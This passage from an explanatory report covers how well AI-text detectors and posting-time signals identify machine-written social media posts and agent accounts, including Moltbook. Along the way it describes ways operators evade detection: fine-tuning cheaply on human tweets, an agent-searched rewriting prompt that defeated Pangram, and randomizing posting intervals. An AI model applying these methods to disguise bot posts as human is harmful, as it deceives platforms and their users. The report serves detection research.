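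The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the type of model. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning mostly helped instruction-tuned models avoid detection, and the cases where it made text easier to detect were mainly base models. All four of Dawkins and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned. A base model has no assistant style to remove, so further training may mostly add quirks from the tuning set.

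The two studies reached similar figures when the detector could learn from the generator's own output. Pagan and colleagues' detector was right 70 to 80% of the time after their best attempts at disguise, and RoBERTa was right 72 to 84% of the time on the models trained on 2,000 tweets. Only Dawkins and colleagues tested a defender without those samples, and its accuracy was close to guessing. Machine posts can therefore remain distinguishable to a detector trained on the generator's output and still be undetectable in practice to a defender who lacks it.

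The figures match partly by chance, though. Pagan and colleagues used mostly small models, included Reddit and Bluesky, and compared machine replies with randomly chosen human ones, while Dawkins and colleagues matched tweets by topic and removed all links and mentions. RoBERTa's accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o was 79.2% with links and mentions left in and 71.6% with them removed. A detector with more training data might also be more accurate than either figure suggests.

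In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) fine-tuned small open-weight models on about 91,000 tweets and had each one reword human tweets while keeping the emotion. They also included "uncensored" variants, which volunteers had retrained to remove safety restrictions. They trained their detectors on output from the same models the detectors were meant to detect.

The best detector's accuracy was 94.5% on the standard version of Mistral, but 77.2% and 89.5% on two uncensored variants. On uncensored versions of the other models, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 86.5% for Qwen2 but only from 92.4% to about 90% for Llama 3. Tuck and Verma attribute the drops to the missing restrictions, and some uncensored models did produce toxic language at close to human rates. But volunteers also retrained these models on new data for other purposes, so the cause is uncertain.

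The amount of human text used in fine-tuning is evidently a poor guide to how human the result will look. Tuck and Verma's standard models stayed easy to detect after training on 91,000 tweets, while training on 2,000 tweets reduced detectability much more in Dawkins and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Tuck and Verma's models always chose the most likely next token, which makes text unusually regular. Their prompts also asked for "creative and diverse linguistic techniques", which is not how most people tweet.

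### Imitation from a few examples

In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested how well examples in the prompt disguise the writing of three current models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, each model read five of the writer's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, then wrote on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. Epoch AI ran the 297 passages of each kind through three commercial detectors, along with 495 human passages from before 2022.

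| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed, plain request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Missed, imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Missed, imitation of blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Missed, imitation of fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Missed, imitation of science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Only Originality.ai missed roughly one in five imitations, the figure Epoch AI uses to summarise the results. Pangram and GPTZero missed 10% and 11%, or 6% and 9% if passages they labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing count as caught.

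The passages were about 500 words long, more than ten times the length of a typical reply, so the test provides little direct evidence about posts. Pangram and GPTZero still caught at least 94% of the blog passages, the closest genre to social media. Short imitations are probably harder to detect. In a test by Dawkins and colleagues, GPTZero caught only 12% of GPT-4o's variations on human tweets at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 86% of the tweets GPT-4o wrote from a topic description. However, the variations kept much of the original tweets' content, so they are closer to paraphrase than to imitation.

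Other tests of prompted imitation give similar results. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which used everyday authors' writing, GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of each model's imitations as human, often fewer than 20%, and almost none of GPT-4o's. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, separated imitations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from human writing with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00, although for GPT-5.5 their classifier relied mostly on length. Some apparent success at imitation may also be copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, one model sometimes reused an author's text when imitating their style.

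Fine-tuning defeats detectors even on longer texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models write literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only a prompt with examples, but 3% of those from ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works. GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. The median cost was $81 per author, and imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on.

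The detectors and models in that experiment are more than a year old, and the companies may since have trained their detectors on fine-tuned output. But ready-made detectors failed on excerpts ten times as long as a reply, so length alone can't explain the failure on tweets.

### Building a detector without the operator's model

A platform could also train a detector on its own AI-written imitations of its users and hope that real bots write similarly. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) used 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Two open-weight models, one small and one large, wrote a reply in each user's place, using a description of the user and sometimes similar earlier conversations.

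Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 on these messages. Neural classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on the imitations reached 0.96 to 0.97 on new users, and 0.92 on messages under 50 characters. The earlier conversations made replies harder to detect, lowering the best classifier's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95.

The same classifiers' AUROC fell to about 0.72 on single tweets from real bots that none of the detectors had trained on, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the existing detectors. So training on home-made imitations recovers part of the lost performance. Averaging the scores of each account's tweets recovered much more, and one classifier reached about 0.97 with 20 tweets per account.

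These bots were fairly easy to detect. The dataset dates from 2023, and its creators found the accounts through tweets that revealed they were bots. None of the imitations came from a fine-tuned model. Trokhymovych and colleagues consider fine-tuning too demanding to be common, but it cost Dawkins and colleagues at most 26 dollars per model. The AUROC of 0.72 therefore probably overstates how well detection would work against an operator who has fine-tuned a model in private.

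## What happens to detectors when new models are released

Fine-tuning a model takes some effort, but a new release changes the style of machine-written posts without anyone trying to evade detection. When a company replaces the model behind its assistant, the text that all its users publish with it changes slightly. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most thorough test of how this affects detectors. They used scientific abstracts, which are longer and more formal than posts, so their percentages won't carry over directly, but the pattern of failures is more likely to apply to posts.

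### Twenty-three versions from three companies

Nakajima and Mizuno started with 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite every abstract. Fourteen versions were from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each version reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The rewrites therefore kept most of the content and differed mainly in style.

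Nakajima and Mizuno used RoBERTa, the neural network that Dawkins and colleagues trained on tweets, as their detector. They set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts that the detector had not seen in training. Between experiments, they changed only which model versions' rewrites the detector was trained on.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. But when a new model comes out, a defender has samples only from older ones. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, these detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released a year later.

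Nakajima and Mizuno then repeated the test with a looser threshold, a simpler detector and a different prompt.

| Detector and test | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the version itself | 100% | 97.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on earlier versions | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| The same, but allowed to flag 5% of human abstracts | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Word-frequency detector, trained on earlier versions | 4.4% | 1.8% |
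| RoBERTa, trained on earlier versions, when the prompt asked only for better clarity and coherence | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The last row comes from a smaller experiment with about 400 training abstracts instead of 3,164, which lowers all its figures. The collapse still appears in every version of the test, so it isn't specific to one detector, threshold or prompt.

The first row of the table rules out convergence with human writing as the main cause. If GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had come to write more like people, a detector trained on their own rewrites would have struggled too. Both models still had a recognisable style, but it differed from their predecessors'.

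Ready-made detectors did much worse than any of the retrained ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four free detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, at the same 1% false-positive rate, and none caught more than 30.3% of any version's rewrites.

### Decay in steps

It would be convenient to give a detector a half-life, h, the time in which the share of machine texts it catches falls by half:

share caught after t months = starting share × 2^(−t/h)

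Nakajima and Mizuno's results show why this would mislead. For each company, they also trained a detector on that company's earliest version and never updated it. The OpenAI detector, trained on GPT-4 from June 2023, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later version. If it initially caught nearly 100%, its half-life was at most three and a half months. The Alibaba detector, trained on Qwen2.5 from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out 23 months later. By the same calculation, its half-life was almost nine years.

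Neither figure helps predict how well detectors will work on the next release, because detection stayed accurate through most releases and then fell sharply at one. A major change in a model's design doesn't reliably predict a drop either. Detectors trained on earlier versions caught 94.7% of the rewrites by Qwen3, which had a new architecture. They caught 99.2% of those by Llama 4, the first of Meta's models in the test to use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

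Detectors can also fail on models older than the ones they were trained on, so a model's release date is a poor guide to whether a detector will catch its text. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions, each pair from the same company. A detector trained on the older version missed most of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and one trained on the newer version missed most of the older version's in 41.

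A platform that retrains its detector only on the newest models could stop detecting bots that run on old ones. An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it for years, and has no particular reason to upgrade if its posts are good enough.

Models from different companies can resemble each other more than an older and a newer model from the same company do. The detector trained on GPT-4o's November 2024 version caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model of about the same age, but the detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4.

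### Measuring how far a vocabulary has moved

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector fails when a new version prefers different words from the ones it learned. To test this, they counted how often each version used each word across all its rewrites and compared the versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two versions with word frequencies P and Q, let M be the average of the two. Then, adding up over all words w:

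JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The result is 0 if each version uses each word as often as the other does, and 1 if they share no words. Here are three invented models with a three-word vocabulary.

| Word | Old version | Minor update | New generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "show" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "quietly" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the old version and the new generation, the average frequencies are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The old version's sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0.5. The new generation's sum is also 0.5, so the JSD is 0.5. For the old version and the minor update, the JSD is about 0.05.

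The number is also the average amount of information, in bits, that one word gives about which of the two versions wrote it, if both are equally likely. In the toy example, "delve" can only come from the old version and "quietly" only from the new one, while "show" gives no information. Half the words identify the version with certainty, so the average is half a bit. Real values will be far smaller, because all models use words like "the" and "of" at similar rates.

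For each of the 253 pairs of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the JSD with the share of rewrites that a detector trained on one version caught from the other, averaged over both directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that detection always transferred worse between versions with more different vocabularies. It was still −0.80 after they adjusted for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions the detectors failed on, were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

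This makes the JSD a promising early warning. A company that runs a detector can have a new model rewrite some old texts on release day and use the word counts to decide whether to retrain. But there were only two large collapses, and a rank correlation doesn't provide a warning threshold. The correlation was also weaker, at −0.66 and −0.73, with two simpler rewriting prompts. A platform can't run this check on a model that an operator has privately adapted.

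Informal rules for spotting AI writing by its style are even less stable. In a sample of 40 abstracts, GPT-5 used more em dashes than the human original in 13 of its rewrites, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, so a reader who had learned to spot GPT-5 by its dashes would not have been able to spot Llama that way. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 rewrites, and GPT-5 did so in seven.

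### The cost of covering every version

The obvious remedy is to collect samples from every model and cover them all. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of doing this.

One approach was to run 23 detectors side by side, each trained on one version, and flag an abstract if any of them flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites by every version. But each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, and together they flagged 11.9%. If their errors had been independent, the total would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), so the errors overlapped more than chance would predict. On a platform with a million posts, 5% of them machine-written, an 11.9% false positive rate would mean about 113,000 false flags to catch about 50,000 machine posts.

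The other way was to train a single detector on a mixture of rewrites by all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. One likely reason is that each version supplied only about 140 of the 3,164 training rewrites, which encourages a detector to learn what the versions have in common. A detector trained on every available rewrite still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's.

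The best compromise was to keep the 23 detectors but tighten all their thresholds until, together, they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. They then caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites but missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's. That is a good result for a journal with samples from every model. A social platform has a harder task, because it doesn't know which models its users run and their posts are much shorter than abstracts.

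### Pangram's uneven record

Companies that sell detectors regularly retrain them on much more data. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each model version and counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The miss rate showed no significant trend by release date, and GPT-5, which had defeated the retrained academic detector, was among the easiest for Pangram to catch. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

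Some of this unevenness may reflect how much each model changed the text, since a detector has less to find when the changes are smaller. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-5's rewrites were on average the farthest from the human originals, and Muse-Glimmer's were among the closest. But this compares only the two extremes, and Muse-Glimmer also came out three months after the version of Pangram that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

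*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested the detector Pangram when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Pangram flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully or partly AI-generated, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance improved greatly after an update in May, which suggests that operators who switched to GPT-5.4 were harder to detect for about two months.

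Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text in the same period. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the length of the texts or their unusual prompt may explain it. Pangram retired the updated version, 3.3.2, in September 2026, so Nakajima and Mizuno's exact figures no longer apply to the product on sale.

### Release-by-release tests on short posts

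There seems to be no release-by-release test on social media posts that includes GPT-5 or anything newer. The closest is *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families, none later than about January 2025. One of its five datasets is made up of social media posts. Each version had to reword 150 human posts, keeping the meaning but changing the words and sentence structure.

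The table shows AUROCs on these posts for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on token probabilities, and RADAR, a trained classifier. It compares the first and last versions Yu and colleagues tested in each model family.

| Model family | Fast-DetectGPT, first → last | RADAR, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 to April 2024) | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (May to November 2024) | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
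| Claude Sonnet (February to October 2024) | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku (March to October 2024) | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters (3.1 to 3.3) | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.73 |

With 150 posts of each kind, a change of less than about 0.09 could easily be chance. Only the drop for Claude Haiku in the table is clearly larger, and it left Fast-DetectGPT rating the machine posts as more human than the human ones. This fits the pattern of long stable periods followed by sudden failures, but it is only one case. Most of the other scores were already so poor that they had little room to fall.

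The results are clearer on the longer texts in EvoBench. Averaged over all five datasets, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on Claude Sonnet rose from 0.85 to 0.86 and then fell to 0.76. On Claude Haiku it fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in a single release, while on four versions of GPT-4 it stayed between 0.77 and 0.79. None of the 14 detectors remained stable across every model family.

Yu and colleagues blame overfitting of detectors to the few model versions in popular benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT isn't trained on labelled examples. It scores text with older reference models, in this case GPT-J and GPT-Neo from 2021, whose predictions probably resemble new models' writing less and less.

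They propose adding the first version of each model family to the data when training detectors. For one detector, this raised the AUROC on a later GPT-4 version from 0.81 to 0.86, but the gains on GPT-4o were only about 0.01. Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment with frozen detectors shows that training on the first version works only while the family keeps its style, as Alibaba's did.

Newer methods can be steadier across model versions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, treat a text's token probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording, and look for rhythms in it. On EvoBench's GPT-4o versions, their detector's AUROC averaged 0.85 and varied by less than 0.01. A second copy, trained on a larger set that included altered and disguised texts, scored 0.81 on the same versions, although it did much better on models it had already seen. Training on more text from old models therefore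 doesn't necessarily prepare a detector for new ones. Liu and colleagues did not report separate results for posts.

Fixed test sets become outdated. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024), which examined short news-like posts, recommended benchmarks that researchers keep regenerating for a particular use. The drop in AUROC that Trokhymovych and colleagues found on real bots' tweets can't show how much a new model release alone affects detectors, because the model, the prompts and the platform all changed at once.

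### When newer models look easier to detect

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, found the opposite trend. They built a collection of English and Russian texts from 38 models and trained detectors to find the machine-written passages in partly human texts. For one detector, the F1 score rose by 0.109 with each later year of model release. Taken at face value, this means newer models are easier to catch.

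Tolstykh and colleagues advise against that reading. The oldest models in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and the first small Llama, were also small, and their text was rare in the detectors' training data. Text from recent commercial models was common in it, and the detectors did best on the kinds of text they had seen most. A second detector showed a much weaker trend of 0.045 a year, which was not significant. Commercial models from the leading companies also produced 4,539 of the 4,716 test texts, while models with at most 8 billion parameters produced only 32.

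The disagreement with EvoBench is therefore mostly superficial. Yu and colleagues' detectors relied on older models, so newer versions tended to be harder to detect. Tolstykh and colleagues' detectors learned mostly from newer models, so older ones were harder to detect. In both cases, a model's distance from the training data explains the results better than its age.

Tolstykh and colleagues also removed whole families of models from training and found that F1 fell by less than 1.5 points. Removing families this way is a much easier test than detecting later models such as GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, where performance collapsed. The removed families, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, came from the same period as models that stayed in the training data, and the DeepSeek model was even built on a version of Qwen. Nakajima and Mizuno also found that detection carries over well between models of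 the same period.

### Learning from the texts as they arrive

Retraining a detector always lags behind a new model's release, because someone must first collect samples from the model. Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, which updates the detector using the unlabelled texts it receives. The method relies on many people using the same few models, so a new model's texts arrive in large numbers and resemble one another.

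Suppose a platform has a large collection of replies that people certainly wrote. It now receives 1,000 new replies, 800 from people and 200 from a model it has never seen. Without any labelled examples from the new model, the program trains a classifier to label all the known human replies as human and as many of the new replies as possible as machine-written. The 800 new human replies look like the known ones, so the classifier can't flag them without also mislabelling known human replies. The 200 machine replies share habits that are missing from the known collection, so the classifier can flag them without making that mistake.

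The program alternates between estimating what share of the new texts is human and training the classifier. In each round, it sets aside that share of the texts, choosing the most human-looking ones, and treats the rest as machine-written.

Ren and colleagues tested adaptive detectors on single sentences from scientific abstracts, with a small neural network as the classifier. Ordinary detectors trained on text from one model did badly on text from others, and one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the text from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The adaptive detectors roughly matched or beat a detector trained on the model that wrote the text.

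Ren and colleagues also ran three rounds in which a coding agent searched for a rewriting prompt that would get past the latest detector. One prompt cut the share of AI abstracts that Pangram caught from 96% to 27%. By the last round, an ordinary detector retrained on all the earlier prompts caught 49% of the machine-written sentences, while the adaptive detector caught 99%. The adaptive detector had no advantage without access to the new texts, so the benefit comes from seeing them.

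The adaptive detector's weakness is its false positives. In the last round, it caught 99% of machine sentences, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on human and machine text, was 94.4%. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. If 5% of posts were machine-written, about two in three flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives, but Ren and colleagues used a fixed one and did not report results at a 1% false-positive rate.

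The method also assumes that the machine texts in a batch resemble one another, which would hold less well for posts. A batch of replies may contain text from dozens of models and prompts, and perhaps only five in a thousand replies would be machine-written. Ren and colleagues found that fairly small amounts of machine text in a batch were enough for detection, but those texts were much more alike than machine texts on a real platform would be. The method should work best against a single operator who floods one topic with posts from one model.

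Ordinary detectors worked almost perfectly on single scientific sentences when they had trained on text from the model that wrote them, so a post's shortness evidently doesn't make detection impossible. However, scientific sentences are far more uniform than replies, which probably explains some of this success.

### When human writing changes

A classifier that treats anything unfamiliar as machine-written will also flag people who write in a new way. If 50 of the 800 human replies in the example used a joke that began last week, the classifier could flag them along with the bots.

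Ordinary detectors have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Most companies train them on aging human texts from before 2022, since nobody can be sure who wrote later ones. Some researchers assume that this hardly matters. For instance, *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) describes a detector designed for changing models on the assumption that human writing is fairly stable over several university semesters.

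Ren and colleagues tested detectors over a longer period by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. They trained detectors on human-written abstracts from that year and ran them on human-written abstracts from the following decade. Their detector wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A popular word-frequency method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written put the share at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, though the true share was practically zero in both years.

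Part of this drift may come from a change in who was writing, because the abstracts come from a preprint site where computer science grew much faster than physics during those years. The cause of the drift hardly matters for a platform, because its users change too.

The adaptive method can help here if the roles are reversed, so that known machine texts are the fixed reference and incoming texts are the unknown mixture. The false-positive rate then stayed at about 10% throughout the decade. But this version was worse at catching machine text, and it assumes that the models' writing doesn't change. On a real platform, people's and models' writing change at the same time, so the detector has no fixed reference.

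Drift may already distort estimates of AI use. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detector's estimate of the rise in AI use was more than three times the adaptive detector's. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, so a large commercial training set seems to have compensated for the drift so far.

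The effect is probably stronger in posts, where slang, jokes and topics change within weeks. It also limits the value of testing a detector on posts from before chatbots, because that test measures false positives on the English of 2018, not on the way people write in 2026.

Models can also change human writing directly, by spreading the words they use unusually often. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), a study of academic papers, found that "significant", one of ChatGPT's overused words, kept becoming more common. Some of its other overused words did not, probably because writers learned which words looked suspicious and chose or edited the model's output to avoid them. A list of typical AI words therefore becomes less useful once it is widely known, since careful users delete those words and other people may start to use them.

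*Human-LLM Coevolution* recommends paying more attention to words that were already common, including those that have become rarer because models avoid them. Few people would notice that they now write "however" slightly less often, so they are unlikely to correct for it. But these small shifts are visible only across thousands of texts, so they can help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from models and are almost useless for deciding whether a person or a model wrote a single reply.

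## Posting times and other behaviour of a single account

A language model's style can change with every release, but an automated account's posting times usually depend on a separate program, the scheduler, which starts the model and publishes the result. If an account replies every 30 minutes, day and night, a person probably isn't running it by hand, however human the replies sound. Timing is evidence of automation, but it can't by itself show that a model wrote the posts.

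### Measuring how regular an account is

A simple measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes between posts. The mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is 0.7 minutes, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 2, 5, 240, 11 and 600 minutes. Its mean is 172 minutes and its standard deviation is 233 minutes, so its CoV is about 1.4. The second account looks more like a person who posts in bursts between work and sleep. An account that posts at random moments, at a steady average rate, has a CoV close to 1 over many posts.

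The coefficient of variation (CoV) does not measure how fast an account posts, because dividing by the mean cancels the units. Gaps of 2, 5, 240, 11 and 600 seconds also give a CoV of 1.4, though hardly anyone can read a post and write a reply in two seconds. The typical gap therefore needs checking as well.

The CoV is also unreliable for short histories. An account with three posts has only two gaps, and its CoV is the difference between them divided by their sum. If the account posts at random moments, its CoV is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the account has a 50% chance of scoring below 0.5 and looking fairly regular. With five posts, the chance is still about 20%.

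### Moltbook, a site for AI agents

The largest test of this signal comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents (programs in which a language model acts on its own) that opened in late January 2026. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first fourteen days. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes the model at a fixed interval called a heartbeat, which was at least four hours for Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post immediately would disrupt that pattern.

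This is a different question from whether a model wrote the text, since a model can write a post that a person ordered.

Li measured the gaps between posts, leaving out comments, for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of these agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

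Li had no ground-truth labels, meaning no list of agents that people were known to be prompting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports the same difficulty, because Moltbook doesn't verify whether an agent acts alone, follows a person's orders or is really a person posing as one. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, but that count doesn't show who prompted which post.

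The shares also depend on the method. A version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) from five days earlier covered a shorter period and included agents with as few as three posts. It classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li attributes the change to the later version covering a longer period and excluding comments. Its higher minimum number of posts probably contributed, because very short histories often look regular by chance. Some agents in the 15.3% may also look regular only by chance.

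A larger problem is that an agent can wake on a perfect schedule and still post irregularly. If it decides at each check whether to post, and does so with probability p, the gaps have a CoV of:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at nine checks out of ten has a CoV of 0.32. If it posts at one check in ten, the CoV is 0.95, almost the same as for random posting. Such an agent would count as autonomous in Li's table only if it posted at more than three checks in four. A more selective agent would look as if a person were interfering.

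### The shutdown as a test

Li had no labels to check the classification against, so the paper uses an unplanned outage instead. According to Li, a security breach forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours. The site then reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the CoV therefore measures human influence.

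The outage could have produced much of this result. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.02, which would put it in the human-influenced group. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second, so the outage seems to have counted as an ordinary gap for any agent that posted both before and after it. A quick return is also better evidence of an attentive owner than of who chooses the posts, because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it.

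Li's figures conflict. In a separate calculation over three-day windows, 47.9% of authors had regular timing just after the restart, the highest share in the study, and Li writes there that the scheduled agents came back before the human operators. The contradiction may arise because a window that starts after the restart leaves out the outage. The 36.9% baseline is also almost identical to the figure in the earlier version, so it probably comes from the old classification. The newer baseline of 54.8% would make the contrast smaller.

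Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive with posts dated on every day from 27 January to 14 April, including 1 and 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) counts 38,166 posts in that archive between the morning of 31 January and the early hours of 2 February, mostly inside the stated shutdown. Li finished the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

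The study shows that a minority of Moltbook's agents posted regularly and most did not, but its evidence that people were behind the irregular ones is weak. An agent's posting times were not significantly associated with its content or with the type of account that owned it. Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different kind of human influence, but the same result would be expected if timing were a poor measure of that influence.

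### Automated accounts with irregular timing

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 days of Moltbook activity, including the 100 busiest agents still active at the end. Ninety-nine had a coefficient of variation (CoV) above 0.7, which the researchers class as irregular, yet these accounts were plainly automated. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across the 100 agents, 26% of gaps were shorter than a second, and long idle periods separated the bursts.

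This calculation mixes posts with comments, which Li avoided because the timing of comments depends on when others post. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable. But the accounts that concern an ordinary platform often do little except reply, so the mixed measure is the relevant one for them. A rule that treats accounts with irregular timing as human would have misclassified nearly all of these agents.

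Reply speed is a better clue for such accounts. Eziz found that Moltbook's agents left most of one another's comments unanswered, but half of their replies came within 4.6 seconds and 88% within 30 seconds. People rarely read a comment and write a reply that fast.

Schedules can also change without anyone changing a particular account. Moltbook shortened its heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. That date falls within the fourteen days Li studied. An agent that followed its instructions exactly could have left 20 gaps of four hours and then 100 gaps of half an hour, which gives a CoV of 1.2.

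Eziz also looked for the four-hour rhythm across the whole site. The method places each event on a four-hour clock face and measures how tightly the events cluster, from 0 for an even spread to 1 if all fall at the same point. The result was 0.03, which means practically no common rhythm. Individual agents could still be regular, since agents that start at different times cancel one another out.

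The same clock-face method, which measures where posts fall within a cycle, could reveal a single account's schedule when the CoV does not. An agent that runs on the hour and half-hour but posts only one time in ten has a CoV of 0.95, yet all its posts fall shortly after the hour or half-hour, which is rare for a person.

### What a better model changes

In typical agent software, the scheduler is separate from the model, so changing the model doesn't remove timing signals, though it can quickly make a text detector unreliable. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, and a timer started each one every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in a week. Switching to a model whose replies were indistinguishable from a human's would not have changed that schedule.

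A newer language model can still change the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the times between an account's posts. It may be more selective about when to post, which raises the CoV, or follow its posting instructions more closely, which lowers it. The underlying schedule stays the same unless the operator changes it.

An operator can easily change an account's posting times. Replacing a fixed 30-minute wait between posts with a random wait, drawn from an exponential distribution with a 30-minute average, raises the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps from 0 to about 1. One more line of code can stop the account posting at night. Both changes are easier than fine-tuning a model on human posts, and neither needs training data or a better model.

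Li argues that the heartbeat signature is difficult to fake because keeping four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort. That is true for a person posting by hand, but any timer can do it. Someone who wants bots to pass as people needs irregular timing, which a random number generator can supply. Gap statistics will therefore mostly catch operators who haven't tried to hide. They are still useful because many operators don't try, but a lack of regular gaps is little evidence that a person is posting.

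### Account age, daily rhythm and reactions to events

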